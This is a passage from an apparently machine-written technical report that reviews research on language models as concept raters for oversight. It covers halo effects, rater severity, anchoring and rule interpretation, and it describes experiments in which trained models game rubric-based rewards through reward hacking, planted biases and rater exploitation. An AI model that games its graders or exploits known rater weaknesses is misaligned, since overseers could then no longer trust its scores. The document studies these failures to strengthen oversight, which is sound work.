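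The missing-digit experiment found leakage in a concept predictor that had never seen the outcome, and a prompted model could easily leak too. The model's probability of "Yes" depends on the whole transcript, not only on the passage that shows the concept. A language model may also recognize a scam from general knowledge, so it may have more undeclared information to leak than the digit network, which could not tell odd from even numbers that way.

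Fixed weights limit how much leakage into any one concept score can change the total. With a weight of 2, the difference between 0.62 and 0.58 changes the total by 0.08 points, which matters only in close cases. But if the same undeclared cue raises 20 concept scores by 0.04 each, and each has a weight of 1, the total rises by 0.8. Leakage between concepts is therefore a bigger concern for long rubrics. A likely source is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects all its scores.

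This protection weakens if developers fit the weights or the threshold to past outcomes. Fitting weights to a prompted rater's soft scores is a form of sequential training, so the rule can learn to use any information those scores carry. Parisini and colleagues expect the same problem in image systems whose concepts come from a language model and whose scores come from a pretrained network, and they recommend testing such systems on data with human-labeled concepts. To avoid this, developers could fit the weights using human concept labels and use the rater's scores only afterward.

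Penalties on extra information require training the concept predictor, so they could work for a reward model that learns its concept scores but not for a language model that developers can only prompt. Hard scores and the two-classifier test work with any rater. Text also allows a more direct check than a saliency map. A developer can delete only the sentence that asks for a password and have the rater score the conversation again. If the score hardly changes, it depended on something else.

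## Audits of language models as concept raters

Most of the leakage experiments used trained image models. Researchers have studied prompted language models as raters using methods from educational testing, a field that has long dealt with human examiners who mark too harshly or let one strong impression affect every mark. These audits cover chatbot answers, summaries and school essays, but not records of AI agents at work. The kinds of error they found are therefore more likely to carry over to oversight than the exact sizes of those errors.

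### Do separate scores measure separate things?

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested four raters on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. Each rater compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response.

If a rater follows its rubric, the five scores should largely determine the overall verdict. The study calls the degree to which they do schematic adherence. To measure it, the researchers fitted

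overall verdict = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b₅s₅ + error

and calculated R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the formula explains. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case a rater combined them in a more complicated way, but this explained at most 4 percentage points more.

| Rater | Explained by a weighted sum | Unexplained by either formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 26.2% |
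| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. Raters were prompted to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question, and a single formula fitted to all the questions would miss those changes in weight. Random variation also counts as unexplained. But it is hard to believe that these two sources account for nine tenths of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts.

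A concept-scored system avoids this problem because a published rule computes the verdict. The problem does affect systems in which a model reads a rubric and gives one overall rating, like the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

A published rule is more vulnerable to factor collapse, in which criteria are so highly correlated that they act as a single criterion. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four raters. A rule with five such concepts contains little more information than one with a single concept, and changing the weights would hardly change the results.

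These correlations could arise even if the raters kept the criteria separate, since correct answers are often complete too. To tell whether the raters confused the criteria, researchers have to remove the effect of overall quality first or compare the model's scores with human graders' scores for the same texts.

### Halo in the essay audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did both in an audit from August 2026. The study was preregistered, so the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them were fixed before data collection began. Twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, which has five competencies worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had already graded. The audit took about 110,000 model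 calls and cost roughly $460.

To estimate halo, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. Halo is the average correlation among the prediction errors for the five scores. On the Brazilian essays, it ranged from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and averaged 0.26.

The preregistered test compared these figures with the halo of the people who graded the English essays. The graders' halo was close to zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, and the models narrowly met the criterion for having more halo than the graders. Because this test compared Portuguese competencies with English ones, Sunkavalli also had the models score the same traits of the same English essays that the people had graded.

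The result reversed, with the models' median halo below that of both human graders on each set: 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on the first, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No model exceeded the higher of the two human figures on either set. The audit therefore found no credible evidence that the models' halo exceeds that of trained people.

It doesn't establish that the models have less halo, either. Including the models in the second analysis was enough to raise the human graders' figures from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Even if the models matched human graders, that would be limited reassurance, because one person's halo affects only the essays she grades, whereas one model may score every case in a system.

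### Why correlated errors matter

Suppose a rule averages k concept scores. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation r. The error variance of the average is

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The first term in the brackets comes from each score's own error, and the second from the correlation between the scores' errors. With ten concepts and independent errors, the error variance of the average is 0.10 times that of one score. If r is 0.8, it is 0.82 times, so the average of ten scores is barely more accurate than a single score. As the number of concepts grows, this fraction approaches r but never falls below it.

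Correlation between scoring errors can greatly change how often a fixed threshold produces wrong flags. Suppose a system averages ten scores for each transcript and flags any average above 0.6. A harmless transcript should average 0.5, but each score has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the system wrongly flags about 6% of such transcripts. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, it wrongly flags about 29%.

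Mixing good and bad concepts in a rule does not protect against the halo effect. If a rule adds points for "helpful" and subtracts them for "judgmental", a favorable overall impression raises the first score and lowers the second, and both errors raise the total.

When errors are correlated, an auditor who finds a mistake in one score has reason to recheck the rest. If that score is 0.3 too high and the correlation r between errors is 0.8, her best guess is that each of the other scores is about 0.24 too high. Correcting only the score she checked would leave most of the error in the total.

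### Errors that several raters share

Averaging several models' scores for each concept removes little error when the models' errors are strongly correlated. The same formula applies, with raters in place of concepts. If three raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the error variance of their average is 87% of a single rater's.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined how much the errors of very different raters overlap. Three raters were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five received the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human scores.

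The three language models judged the 12 errors that Jev made with the most confidence in each of seven groups of graded criteria. Of their 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be about 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer on other cases with the same criterion and human score. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

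Some of these errors may come from questionable human scores. Several people had scored 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The criteria the models read may also have left out conventions that the human graders knew. But the overlap was not limited to disputed cases, and in all seven groups the raters agreed with one another more than with the human scores.

Taking the median of several raters' verdicts never reliably beat the most accurate single rater. Jev and the language models also gave lower scores than people did, on average, in six of the seven groups, and averaging does not reduce an error that every rater makes in the same direction.

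If an auditor checks a suspicious score by asking a second model, its agreement should therefore not reassure her much. The overlap was high even between models from different companies, so she would learn more by reading the text herself.

### Severity, new versions and fixed thresholds

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than a reference, in this case the human scores. On the Brazilian essays, severity varied by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

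| Rater | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
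| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a rater, doesn't show how harsh or lenient the rater is, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores are 149 points apart. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human graders differed by about 1%. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human graders when measured by standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison because there were more models than people.

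Severity matters most when a fixed threshold decides the outcome. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian exam, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are not perfect. But on one set of English essays with a trained grader as the reference, models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, depending on the model. A second trained grader wrongly failed 4%.

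A new version of a model can score very differently from the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Nova Lite's successor scored 125 points higher, Llama 4 scored 71 points lower than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes in how the provider served them may account for part of these shifts.

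In the transcript example from the start of this report, the total was 2.6 and the threshold was 2.5. If a new version of the rater scored all three concepts 0.1 lower, the total would fall to 2.0 and the flag would disappear, although neither the transcript nor the rule had changed. A team that tracked flags over time might conclude that its assistant had become safer.

Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would be silent, meaning that severity would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same. The data refuted this, since agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. However, people can notice a shift this way only if they keep measuring agreement, and a change in agreement doesn't show whether the scores went up or down.

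Running the same rater several times makes its score more stable but not more accurate. One or two runs were enough for a reproducible score. But even the best models matched a human grader's scores more closely than a second human did on only one of the four English sets.

### How numbers in the prompt affect scores

A rater's score can also depend on which end of the scale is good. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions in each rubric but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 and compared them with the originals. Since models do not always repeat their own scores, they calculated

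direction effect = agreement between two original runs − agreement between an original and a reversed run

They tested seven models on five benchmarks. The effect exceeded 0.02, their threshold for ordinary variation, in 30 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. When scoring summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90% of the time but gave an equivalent score on the reversed scale only 65% of the time. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%.

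For six of the seven models, reversal affected consistency with the source text least among the summary criteria. A rater can check consistency against a document. Reversal affected coherence and relevance more. This would be a reason to prefer concepts with a clear external reference, but on another benchmark safety was among the most affected criteria, even though its definitions were fairly explicit.

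A developer who reverses a scale, perhaps so that high numbers are good for every concept, should therefore set the threshold again instead of converting it. An auditor also can't assume that a score of 4 exactly matches the rubric's description of 4. Averaging scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, but the gains were small, and averaging requires scoring everything twice. Kim and colleagues did not test yes-or-no questions, which might avoid the problem.

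Earlier scores can influence later ones too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the answer.

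Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Because the pass mark stayed at 4.0, the share of passing answers fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number.

The same study used 441 messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for each message the older classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 adopted the false label in 10% of the cases it would otherwise have classified correctly.

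This matters for appeals because, if a user disputes a flag and the system sends the rater both the transcript and the original score, the second score is not independent. Telling the model to ignore the earlier information prevented the loss of accuracy on messages that the older classifier had got right, but failed on the one numerical task where it was tried. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the numerical effect larger. The simplest solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

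Anchoring may also contribute to halo, because a rater that scores a whole rubric in one response has its earlier scores in context when it writes the later ones. These experiments did not test this.

### Disagreement over what a concept means

Raters can disagree because they understand a concept differently, even when each applies its own reading consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

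The researchers also asked the models to apply the rules broadly or narrowly. Without such instructions, all five leaned toward broad readings overall, but this varied by rule. For instance, most read the rule against offending non-Western traditions narrowly. Replacing the rater can therefore change a concept's meaning while its name and weight stay the same, so that the old threshold applies to scores that mean something different. An auditor can't tell from a low score for "caution" whether the rater read the concept broadly or narrowly.

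Publishing a method of interpretation with each rule can reduce disagreement. He et al. tried 12 methods, based on legal practice, on the five rules that caused the most disagreement. The models usually disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no method to follow, though for some rules only a few methods helped.

Rewording the rules reduced disagreement even more, as measured by entropy, which is 0 when all judgments match and 1 when they split evenly. This result is less convincing because the researchers used one model with 12 methods of interpretation, which doesn't show whether separate models would agree. The table gives three of the five rules they revised.

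| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

The first revision changes what the rule requires. A soup recipe would fail the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it satisfies the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. Raters can easily agree on the new rule because almost every ordinary response satisfies it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions did not consider the change in meaning substantial, but an auditor could no longer use the rule to find out whether an assistant actively opposes cruelty.

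More detailed definitions can make a rater less sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompts of seven models. They estimated each text's underlying quality and measured how much it varied among texts with the same score. They then calculated how much this measure of precision changed across versions of the prompt, and considered a relative variation below 0.10 acceptable.

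When GPT-4o scored the naturalness of dialogue, a more detailed definition reduced the variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it further to 0.01. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed definitions made GPT-4o-mini worse on all five criteria, so a developer would have to test each change on the model that will do the scoring.

Detailed definitions did little to improve reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts. With the original yes-or-no question, all seven models had a reliability below 0.55 on "understandability", compared with a common minimum of 0.70. A longer scale helped more on other criteria. For naturalness, reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three levels and between 0.91 and 0.95 with five, but seven levels brought no consistent further gain. Finer scores also leave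 more room for leakage.

### Reducing halo and severity

Scoring each concept in a separate call is a direct way to reduce halo. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper models on 125 Brazilian essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. If halo equaled the correlation between errors, this drop would reduce the error variance of a five-score average from 45% to about 33% of a single score's. With independent errors, it would be 20%.

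Separate calls are not very expensive, because each call is shorter. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, they cost roughly 20% to 80% more than scoring a whole rubric at once. But they barely reduced the errors that different raters share. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors with separate calls and 96.8% without. Feuer and colleagues also found that switching to separate scoring changed the scores considerably, though the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same. A developer who switches therefore needs to set the threshold again.

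Auditors can measure a rater's severity by having it score anchor cases that people have already scored. The simplest correction subtracts the average difference between the rater's scores and the human scores from each score the rater gives. In the essay audit, this reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors reduced it to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first ten anchors, and most of the error remained because the raters also disagreed with people about individual essays.

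For Nova Lite at the pass mark of 600, correction with 100 anchors cut the share of all essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The system still got about a quarter of essays wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models is fit to make such decisions alone. An overseer would face a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed violations.

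A single correction can also be wrong for part of the scale. Compared with human graders, the models were harsher toward good essays than toward weak ones on two of the four English sets. One set showed no difference, and the other showed the reverse. Severity also changed when the same essays received one overall score instead of five separate ones. Anchor cases should therefore come from the system's own rubric and cover the full range of scores. For rare violations, this requires finding enough real examples for people to score.

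Fixing the rater's version prevents unplanned shifts only while the provider keeps that version available. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. A developer can avoid losing access by running an open-weight model. Otherwise, scoring the same anchor cases with the old and new versions shows how much the scores have moved. With 20 essays, this would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the other, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays. Using 100 anchors to correct the new version's scores removed the spurious 133-point drop on average, leaving an error of about 13 points or less in 95% of cases.

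*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method for limiting the effect of a bias without removing its cause. The method measures how much the bias moves the scores, pulls all the scores toward a central value, and adds random noise. This guarantees that the measured bias will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method can also treat poor schematic adherence as a bias.

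This guarantee is of little use for a fixed threshold. Pulling scores together shrinks real differences along with the biased ones. If the threshold moves with the scores, only the noise can change a verdict. The formula sets only a maximum for the noise, so the guarantee comes entirely from the shrinking. But the noise could cause the same transcript to be flagged one day and not the next, and an auditor would have no reason to give the user for the difference.

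## Training experiments: do models learn to game the concept scores?

The raters in those audits scored texts that nobody had written to influence their scores. During training, however, a rater's mistake that rarely matters for ordinary text can become common once it earns the overseen model a reward. A 2023 experiment suggested that scoring named concepts reduces this problem, but in 2026, longer training runs produced gaming in most of the settings researchers tried.

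### Early evidence from choosing among answers

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built a reward model from 13 named features, such as factual accuracy, enough detail and excessive length. A prompted language model rated each answer on each feature from 1 to 10. Logistic regression then learned weights for these scores and for the answer's length, using pairs of answers in which people had preferred one:

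probability that people prefer A to B = σ(λ₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + λ₁₄(a₁₄ − b₁₄))

Here a and b are the two answers' scores, each λ is a weight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The regression fits only 14 weights. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, as a conventional reward model. The 14-feature model had two versions, one with Flan-T5-XL as its rater and one with GPT-3.5.

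The experiment used best-of-n selection and did not train an overseen model. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n makes it more likely that the answers include one the reward model overrates.

To measure overrating, Go and colleagues treated a separate reward model as the true judge and labeled the training pairs with its verdicts. When the trained reward model picks the best of n answers, the average score it gives its picks rises with n. If the true judge's average also rises, the picked answers are getting better. The gap between the two averages grew more slowly for the 14-feature models than for the conventional one. On assistant conversations, the rank correlation between the averages was 0.93 for the Flan-T5 version with named features and 0.67 for the conventional model. On forum questions, the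 correlations were 0.93 and 0.06, respectively. The GPT-3.5 version did even better, but the researchers tested it only up to n = 16, compared with 256 for the others.

They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, and asked Claude 2 to compare that answer with a random one of the 16. On the conversations, Claude 2 preferred the picked answer 81.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the rater, 74.2% with Flan-T5 and 58.8% with the conventional model. On the forum questions, the figures were 67.2%, 58.0% and 56.4%, and the last two are too close to tell which model did better.

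Naming many features explains only a small part of this advantage. When Flan-T5 rated the conversations on "helpfulness" alone, the win rate was 70.7%, about three quarters of the way from the conventional model's rate to the full list's. The researchers suspect their conventional model had too few examples to learn from. A conventional model that others trained on far more data won 82.9% of its comparisons.

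The fitted weights are also harder to interpret than they look. The Flan-T5 version gave small negative weights to "relevance" and "readability", which almost no one considers faults. The features overlap, so one weight can partly correct for another, but an auditor who took the weights literally would conclude that the system penalizes relevant answers.

### Training against a weak and a strong rater

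*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when researchers trained a model on rubrics and kept checking it with other raters. The overseen model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the questions came from medicine and science. There were four main runs, one for each combination of subject and rater. The reward was

reward = [Σ w·g over good properties + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over bad properties] / Σ |w|

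where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the rater finds the property in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The problem with this formula described earlier did not arise here, because every criterion in the training data had a positive weight. The reward was simply the weighted share of criteria that the rater credited.

The weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong rater, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. In most of its errors, the weak rater credited criteria that the answer had not met, and training can amplify this kind of error.

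The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the same answers on the same criteria, but their scores never entered the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training rater had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

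Suppose the rater newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. If only two of the panel models had rejected it, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak rater, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong rater, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the overseen models were larger, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak rater again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

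Part of this rise could be noise. If the rater credits a criterion by mistake at one check, misses it at the next and credits it again later, the criterion counts as newly credited twice. Such flips make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the medical model trained with the weak rater also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, later in training. With GPT-4.1 as the rater, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong rater reached 0.316.

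Even the model trained with the weak rater finished well above its starting point. Much of the later training went into gaming, but most of the earlier gains remained, at least as measured by the rubrics.

The strong rater's exploitation rates may partly reflect errors by the panel. On answers that human experts had graded, the panel models had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong rater scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By this test it was as good as the panel that was correcting it, so some of the credits marked "incorrect" were probably correct. The weak rater scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, a fairly small deficit before training compared with the difference it made afterward.

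### How the raters failed

The four runs produced 53,447 criterion-level cases in which the training rater gave credit and no panel member did. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the logical error in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three types of error were about equally common.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a recommendation and a comparison with the alternative, and the rater would give credit for the recommendation alone. It did this even though it was instructed to require every part.

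In 35% of cases, the rater credited something the answer never stated, either because it seemed to follow from the rest or because the answer made a claim without the reason the criterion asked for. In the remaining 29%, the rater accepted a related idea in place of the required one, or accepted any text on the right topic.

The weak rater made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the errors come from the task of checking criteria and that switching vendors would not eliminate them. Rubric writers can reduce the first type by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones. The other two are harder to fix by rewriting the rubric, since they depend on how strictly the rater interprets it.

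### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. The same researchers therefore propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which a developer can compute from the overseen model alone. The model first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in front of it. The developer then calculates how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

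gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the model's answers without the rubric have become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

Across the four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak rater, the gap peaked partway through training and then leveled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping where the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The measure works, but the loss it prevented in these runs was small.

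In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the medical rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, its score stayed at or below 0.38 throughout training under the weak rater. This gap is only limited evidence against the training, because about half of the rubrics' weight was on specific statements that the answer had to contain, so putting the rubric in the prompt gave the model much of the answer.

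### When the list is incomplete

To separate the rater's errors from gaps in the rubric, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong rater with answers from the untrained model. The panel judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Both methods gave a clear winner for 432 of 500 prompts. Of those 432, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it didn't.

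The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 28% of the presence criteria to meeting 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

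Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not rise. The trained model apparently made more mistakes because it wrote more. A longer answer with the same error rate got a lower correctness rating because the scale counted errors, but a patient reading it would still come across more false claims.

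The size of the reversal depends on how the judges were instructed. Their prompt did not include the rubric, but it told them to rate the qualities in the table and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That long answer is much like what the trained model tends to write. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts with a clear winner, and the untrained model's overall advantage was only 0.24 points. Physicians' rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, at about 23%, but the model never trained on them, so the questions probably explain the difference.

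Using a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, reduced this problem but did not remove it. With it, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

The self-internalization gap would not have revealed any of this. It kept improving to the end of both runs with the strong rater, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, including the rubric's omissions.

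### Planting a known bias in the rater

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a rater's quirks a model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a quirk themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric and a second checks it for a chosen pattern:

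training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the pattern is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the model began to earn reward from the pattern instead of the task. They dated the start of gaming to the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the pattern was common among top-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

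They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on instruction following and on health questions, with four patterns for each task. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. In the table, the odds ratio compares how often the pattern occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A value above 1 means the pattern was more common in successful answers.

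| Task | Rewarded pattern | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | A fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

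Within each task, gaming began earlier when the pattern was more strongly associated with success. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on the task makes such a pattern more common by accident, and the bonus then reinforces it. For a pattern associated with failure, the bonus must first outweigh the loss in rubric score. There were only six runs, but the order in which gaming began stayed the same when they changed the size of the bonus. If the result holds more widely, the concepts most exposed to early gaming are those that plausibly go with success, such as "cites sources".

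How fast gaming spread depended on how hard the pattern was to write. When asked to, the model produced the particular words every time, the well-wishing phrases 99% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the fixed structure only 66% of the time. Use of the first three rose sharply within 100 steps of the start of gaming. The fixed structure spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers regardless of the size of the bonus. A more capable model would presumably find few patterns hard to write, so difficulty may not keep slowing gaming as models improve.

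In the two runs without gaming, the model was rewarded for a fixed structure in health answers and for well-wishing phrases in instruction following. The researchers think these patterns were too rare in those tasks for the model to produce them during training. This fits the theoretical point that training can't reinforce a trick the model never tries. Longer training might have changed the result.

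The damage varied widely between planted biases. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. When training rewarded particular words or well-wishing phrases, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, still slightly better than before training. When it rewarded self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On instruction following, all three runs with a planted bias ended below the untrained model.

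CHERRL also made it possible to test ways of spotting gaming from training logs. An AI agent compared early and late answers, guessed the pattern, and then narrowed down when it started. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 separate steps without comparing them, missed the gaming in three of the six logs. Self-praise, for example, may look like an odd style in a single answer, but it is hard to miss when it spreads over 400 steps. All six logs contained gaming, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

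### Changing the criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed rubric gives the model an unchanging target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of prompts, so a template that satisfies the rater on one prompt will earn reward on the others that share the criterion. To counter this, they remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

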